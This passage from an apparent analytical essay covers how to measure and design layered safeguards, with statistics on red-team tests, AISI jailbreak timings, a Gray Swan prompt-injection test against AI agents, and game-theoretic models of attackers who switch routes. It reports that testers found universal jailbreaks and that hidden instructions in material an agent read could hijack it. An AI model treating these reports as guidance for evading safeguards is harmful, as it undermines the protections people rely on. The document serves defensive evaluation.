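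(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. Statisticians call this the rule of three. (A teaching note from the University of York uses 2.5% instead of 5%, which raises the limit to about 3.7/N.)

| Independent trials without a success | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
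| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

Three hundred failed attacks in a row are therefore compatible with a system that one attack in a hundred would breach. To support a claim of one in a million, the tester needs about three million failed attacks in a row. If one attack succeeds, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/N, and the tester needs about 4.7 million attacks in total to support the same claim.

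An expert who makes 50 attempts on each of 250 working days a year would take 240 years to reach three million. A program making ten attempts per second would take about three and a half days. According to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, the rule applies only if the trials are independent and all have the same chance of success. Sending the same text three million times to a filter that always gives the same verdict counts as one trial. The 300 attempts on Llama-2 were three runs of the same 100 requests. If each request got the same result in all three runs, there would be only 100 independent trials and the limit would be 3%.

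An adaptive attacker violates the second condition by learning from failures. Treating a complete campaign as one trial helps, since every campaign can start with the same knowledge and budget. But a campaign may take hours or weeks, so running three million of them isn't feasible.

The limit also covers only the kind of attack that the tester used. If the first attack in the seven-safeguard study had failed three million times against the guard model, the testers would still have learned nothing about the second attack. Testers can vary their attacks, but they can't sample methods that nobody has invented yet, so a bound of one in a million can be correct for every attack in the test and far too low for one invented later.

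Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that analysts who see no events should also use what they already know about the problem. For AI safeguards, that includes the results of earlier tests. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its testers have found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests, in every system they have examined. A developer whose own test finds no successful attacks should probably suspect the test before concluding that its system has no such jailbreak.

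### Strength in attempts and hours

When attackers eventually succeed against every system, a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how much effort they made. One way to report both is to measure the success rate at several limits on the attacker's effort. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, published by OpenAI, attackers hid malicious instructions in material that an AI agent would read. They had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

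We can't tell from these figures what would happen with more attempts. If every attempt against Astra had the same independent chance of success, 8.5% in 15 attempts would mean about 0.6% per attempt and about 45% in 100 attempts. But if the attacks always worked in 8.5% of the scenarios and never in the others, the figure would stay at 8.5% however many attempts the attacker made. Results for different numbers of attempts help to distinguish these cases, and Gray Swan's test includes figures for 1, 10 and 15 attempts.

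AISI measures how long an expert must work to find a universal jailbreak. Between two systems released six months apart, that time rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours, roughly a factor of 40. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which companies guard against more heavily than most other harms. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the AISI researcher Davies, gives times of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. An operator therefore can't apply the time measured for one kind of harm to another.

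The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model and obtained hacking advice in about six hours.

The time needed to find an attack is easier to understand than a pass rate, but a single result is a very rough measurement. If that time varies as much as the wait for a random event, one result of 7 hours is compatible with an average of anywhere from about 2 hours to more than 270. A 40-fold difference between two single results could then mean that the true averages are almost the same or that they differ more than a thousandfold. Experts' times probably vary less than that, but testers should still use several independent teams.

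The time an attack takes also depends on what other people have already found. AISI's 10-minute attack used a publicly known weakness, while the 7-hour attack required a new one. Once somebody shares the new method, the next attacker may need only minutes, unless the company has fixed the weakness. Another test is to offer a bounty, which pays outsiders for finding a way through. A successful claim shows that somebody thought the reward was worth the work, but a bounty may go unclaimed only because few skilled people tried.

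A tester can find out whether the layers' difficulties multiply by measuring the effort needed to defeat them separately and together. Suppose an expert typically needs 10 minutes against an unprotected model, 40 minutes when only the first safeguard is on, and 100 minutes when only the second is on. If the second safeguard makes the first redundant, the pair should also take 100 minutes. If each safeguard adds a fixed amount of time, the pair should take 10 + 30 + 90 = 130 minutes. If each multiplies the time, by 4 and by 10, the pair should take 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 minutes.

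AISI didn't publish the time for each layer alone, so its results can't be used to tell these cases apart. A tester who collects those times would need many measurements to separate 100 minutes from 130, but far fewer to rule out 400. Each measurement also needs a new expert, because someone who has already beaten the first safeguard will use what they learned when attacking both together.

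## Choosing between a stronger gate, another layer and a closed route

Timing the layers separately and together shows roughly which rule the system follows, and that rule largely determines which repair to make first. The table shows the effect of doubling the difficulty of one gate at a time, using the three gates that need 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts.

| Rule | Attempts now | Double the 10 | Double the 100 | Double the 1,000 |
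|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Sum | 1,110 | 1,120 | 1,210 | 2,110 |
| Product | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |

Under the weakest-link rule, the easiest route is the first one to fix. Strengthening its gate helps only up to 100 attempts, because that is what the next easiest route takes. Closing the route also raises the number of attempts an attacker needs to 100, so closing it is probably better if few people use it. Adding a second 10-attempt gate to the same route would raise the number to 20 if an attacker can break the two gates separately, and to 100 if not.

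Under the sum rule, doubling the hardest gate adds more attempts than doubling any other. But a repair that adds a fixed 100 attempts raises the total equally at any gate, so the designer has to know whether the money buys a percentage increase or a fixed number of attempts. A fourth gate of 10 attempts would raise the total only from 1,110 to 1,120. Stopping the attacker from breaking the gates separately could add far more attempts than any of these changes.

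Under the product rule, doubling the number of attempts needed to pass any one gate doubles the total, so the designer should double whichever gate is easiest to strengthen. This is often the weakest gate, where going from 10 attempts to 20 may take only a few new rules. Adding a fourth gate that takes 10 attempts to pass multiplies the total by 10, to ten million, provided no route avoids it.

### More layers, stricter gates or better detection

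AI may let attackers make far more attempts, each different from the last. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) calculates how much defenders would have to add to keep up. If each of n defences fails with probability p, independently of the others, and every attempt has to beat them all at once, the chance of at least one breach in N attempts is 1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N. Ten defences that each fail 43% of the time keep that chance at about one in a thousand against five attempts, and 25 such defences are enough to keep it that low against a million.

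Attackers are harder to stop when they learn from failures and the defences they break stay broken, so the defender has to detect them before they break every defence. Lohn's example has 100,000 attackers and 15 defences. Each defence takes an average of 20 attempts to break, and each failed attempt has a 5% chance of being detected. Detection ends the attack, and the defender then repairs all the defences. Lohn puts the chance of a breach below 5%.

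That figure is much too low, because the calculation assumes that every attacker fails the average number of times. Some will fail less often by luck, and among 100,000 attackers these lucky ones determine how many get through. By the formula for exclusion after a failure, an attacker beats one defence undetected with probability 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.513, and all fifteen with probability 0.513¹⁵, or about one in 22,000. Four or five of the 100,000 attackers should therefore get through.

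| Change to the defences | Chance of a breach if every attacker has average luck | Chance of a breach if luck varies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 99% |
| 30 defences instead of 15 | 1 in 50 million | 0.02% |
| 40 attempts to break each, instead of 20 | 1 in 110 million | 0.9% |
| 10% chance of detection instead of 5% | 1 in 110 million | 1.2% |

Lohn's main conclusion still holds, since 22 defences would bring the chance of a breach back below 5%. But the three improvements no longer have similar effects. Doubling the number of defences now leaves about a fiftieth as much risk as either of the other changes, because an attacker may get past a few defences by luck but hardly ever past thirty. Fifteen more defences could cost much more than better detection, though, and Lohn notes that many defences may slow work down and annoy users.

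### An attacker who changes route

Someone who fails twice at a login page can try the recovery page and return to the login page later. *Security Games with Layered Defenses* (Ling, Černý and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two routes, each with a gate. An attacker gets through the first gate 80% of the time on the first attempt and 60% on the second, and through the other gate 70% of the time. An attacker who starts at the first gate and switches after a failure gets in within two attempts 94% of the time, compared with 92% for one who stays.

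That model covers only separate chains of gates. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (Tan, Chin and Ling, 2026) extends it to maps built by joining pieces end to end, where the attacker must pass both, or side by side, where the attacker needs to pass only one. Each attempt on a gate takes a set amount of time. The chance of success never rises after a failure, and a gate locks after a fixed number of failures. The attacker sees the result of every attempt and can switch routes at any time, and broken gates stay open. The attacker scores e^(−λT) for reaching the target after a total time T, and zero for never reaching it. A larger λ means that delay reduces the score faster.

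A complete plan has to cover every possible sequence of successes and failures, so the number of plans grows exponentially with the size of the map. Tan and colleagues prove that the attacker can still play perfectly by giving each available gate a number, called its index, and always trying the gate with the highest. The index is the guaranteed payment that would make the attacker indifferent between accepting it now and trying the gate once more. Let p be the chance that the next attempt works, r the reward behind the gate, and β = e^(−λℓ) the discount for an attempt that takes time ℓ. The payment γ then satisfies

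γ = β[pr + (1 − p)γ], so γ = βpr/(1 − β(1 − p))

If more gates lie behind this one, the value of continuing through them replaces r. The index doesn't depend on how attempts on alternative routes have gone, which makes it quick to calculate. Tan and colleagues' program found the indices for every test network in under 15 seconds, while a standard method hit the 15-minute limit on all of them.

One of their examples shows how an analyst can misjudge where the attacker will go. Gate A always gives way after 2.5 units of time and leads straight to the target. Gate B always gives way after 1 unit and leads to twenty more gates, each of which leads to the target. Each of the twenty allows one attempt, which takes 0.1 units and succeeds 10% of the time. With λ = 1, going through A scores e^(−2.5) ≈ 0.082.

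The attacker has to beat B only once, and can then try the twenty gates in turn and return to A if all twenty attempts fail. This plan scores 0.177. An analyst who lists the routes separately, each with its own copy of B, misses it. That analyst finds twenty routes that score about 0.1 × e^(−1.1) ≈ 0.033 each, and concludes that the attacker will choose A.

Both plans always reach the target eventually, so these scores aren't success rates. The average time falls only from 2.5 units to about 2.2, but the score more than doubles because the plan through B finishes within 1.7 units in over half of attempts, and the formula gives early finishes much more weight. Tan and colleagues also suggest treating time as exposure to detection. The scores then become the attacker's chances of reaching the target before the defender notices, about 8% and 18%.

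Delays also hold up honest users, so the defender in this game has a fixed amount of delay to divide among the gates. The defender tries to minimise the score of an attacker who plays perfectly. In the example, a defender who expects the attack through A might add 2.5 units of delay there, which would leave the attacker's score at 0.176. Adding only 0.77 units to B would cut it to 0.082, because B slows all twenty routes behind it.

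A defence designed for an attacker who follows a fixed path or a simple habit can therefore be in the wrong place. Ling and colleagues prove that the best defence against an attacker who always takes the most promising next step can be arbitrarily bad against one who plans ahead. In simulations in *The Illusion of Optimal Defense* (Shin, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), an adaptive attacker found efficient detours around defences that an optimisation program had placed in advance. *Optimizing defensive resource allocation in layered systems* (2026), which uses data on US school shootings, finds that strengthening outer layers lowers risk because they also protect whatever lies behind them. It adds that a model of purely strategic attackers can be a poor guide when many attackers don't plan strategically.

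Few operators could use Tan and colleagues' method directly, because it requires the chance of success at every gate after every possible number of failures. It also doesn't cover an attacker who must complete several branches in any order, a problem they prove is NP-hard. But an operator can look for gates that many routes share without these probabilities.

### When different people own the gates

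The best repair may be one that nobody has a reason to pay for. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, compares three ways in which the work of several defenders can combine, using city walls as an illustration. If the builders' combined work determines the strength of one wall, security depends on total effort. If attackers can climb the wall at its lowest point, it depends on the weakest link. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, it depends on the best shot. (Total effort here means the defenders' work, which is a separate matter from adding up an attacker's costs.)

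Three hypothetical teams would find it worth spending 2, 5 and 9 days a month on security if each were on its own. When security depends on the weakest link, no team has a reason to spend more than 2 days, because work above the lowest level achieves nothing. When it depends on total effort or the best shot, the third team spends 9 days and the others spend none. If a fourth team joins that would spend only 1 day on its own, the weakest link falls to 1 day, while the total effort and the best shot stay at 9.

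Teams that run separate routes to the same harm are in the weakest-link case, so a company should set a minimum standard for all of them. Varian finds that making people pay for any failure they cause doesn't generally produce the right effort in this case, but penalising only those who fall below a set standard of care can. In the total-effort case, the penalty should fall on whoever can reduce the risk most cheaply.

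Teams that run successive layers on one route are closer to the best-shot case. Each team has a reason to rely on the strictest layer, so the company may end up with one good layer and several that nobody maintains. Someone has to be responsible for checking that each layer would still work if the others failed.

### Waiting to see what attackers do

A defender who controls everything may still not know which link is weakest. When UK banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops declined, but fraud at foreign cash machines and in purchases made without the card rose sharply. The banks had expected some of this shift, but not its speed.

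In *The Iterated Weakest Link*, Böhme and Moore (2010) model a defender who faces 25 threats and knows what it costs to stop each one, but has only a rough idea of what each would cost an attacker. The attacker knows the true costs and uses the cheapest attack that makes a profit. The defender must buy all defences at the start in one version of the model, but can add more after each round in the other.

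| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defences bought if there is no later chance | Rounds with an attack | Defences bought at first if more can follow | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| Moderate | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| High | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| Very high | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

At moderate uncertainty, a defender who can wait buys fewer defences at first and suffers more attacks, but the return on security spending rises from 31.2% to 52.8% because less of the money goes on threats that never arrive. At high uncertainty, a defender with only one chance to buy buys no defences. Böhme and Moore conclude that some breaches are a side effect of sensible spending and don't prove incompetence.

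Their result depends on the defender being able to afford the lesson. Each attack in the model costs $25,000, against an asset worth $1 million. Roughly, putting off a defence for a year makes sense if

(chance of a successful attack that year) × (loss) < cost of the defence that year

Assuming a 20% chance of attack and a defence that costs $10,000 a year, waiting is reasonable if an attack would cause a $25,000 loss, because the expected loss is only $5,000. If an attack would cause a $10 million loss, the expected loss is $2 million, and waiting would be a mistake even if the chance of attack were only 0.2%.

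Waiting is unacceptable when a single failure would kill people, destroy the organisation or release something nobody can take back, because the defender may not get another chance to use the lesson. Agnarsson and colleagues urge designers to avoid "game-over components", which are parts whose capture completely defeats the system. Waiting also fails if the defender wouldn't notice the attack. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the weak link may go unfixed for years. Böhme and Moore count only the defender's own losses, so a company that follows their model may wait too long when most of the harm would fall on other people.

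### What another layer costs

Each new gate can also stop honest users. If n gates each wrongly stop a share f of harmless requests, and their mistakes are independent, the share that at least one gate stops is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If each gate stops 1% of harmless requests, seven gates together stop about 6.8% of them, and thirty stop 26%. An AI agent whose task takes twenty harmless actions, each checked by seven such gates, would finish without a wrongful stop only 24% of the time. Keeping the total for seven gates at 1% would require each to stop only about 0.14% of harmless requests, which would usually mean loosening the gates and letting more attacks through. Real layers can produce more wrongful stops than this calculation suggests, as when Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven safeguards together refused harmless requests that none of them had refused alone.

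Sending the stopped requests to a person shifts the burden of false alarms to the reviewer. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, seven gates produce about 680 false alarms for every attack. A reviewer who sees that many harmless requests may start approving requests out of habit, which weakens the last gate.

A new layer can also contain flaws that give attackers another way in. For instance, anyone who takes over a scanner that reads every employee's files can read those files too. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of a breach each year, and a new layer would prevent half of those breaches but has a 0.6% chance of letting an intruder in through its own flaws. The yearly risk becomes 1 − 0.995 × 0.994 ≈ 1.1%, higher than before. If the risk had started at 10%, the same layer would have cut it to about 5.6%. The safer a system already is, the fewer flaws a new layer can have and still be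 worth adding.

### One very strong gate or several weak ones

A designer might try to match one gate that takes 1,000 attempts to break with several that take 10 each. If the difficulties multiply, three weak gates are enough. If the attacker can break them one at a time, it takes a hundred. If each of those wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, together they would block 63%. If all the weak gates miss the same attacks, adding more of them won't match the strong gate. A designer who can't show that the difficulties multiply should therefore usually prefer the strong gate, which is also easier to maintain and to test thoroughly.

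The reason to add a second gate is that the strong gate may be weaker than it looks. Suppose a designer calculates that the strong gate lets through one attack in a million, but there is a 1% chance that a hidden flaw lets everything through. The overall chance that an attack passes is then about 1%, nearly all of it from the flaw. Cutting the calculated rate to one in ten million would barely change that figure. A second gate that lets through one attack in ten would cut it to about 0.1%, if it works differently enough not to share the flaw.

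An attacker who knows the flaw in the strong first gate needs only about ten attempts on average to pass the second, so the second gate doesn't make up for a broken first gate. The second gate may be more useful as an alarm. If the first gate works, almost no attacks should reach the second, so a blocked attack there is a sign that the first has failed. If the defender has a 50% chance of noticing each failed attempt, and shuts the route on noticing one, the attacker succeeds with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 18%. If nobody reads the second gate's records, the attacker can keep trying until an attempt works.

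How many layers to add therefore depends on how well the designer can check the strong gate. A small program that engineers can verify completely may deserve most of the budget. An AI filter whose pass rate comes from tests on known attacks deserves less trust, so the designer should probably spend next on a different kind of gate behind it and assign someone to investigate whatever that second gate blocks.
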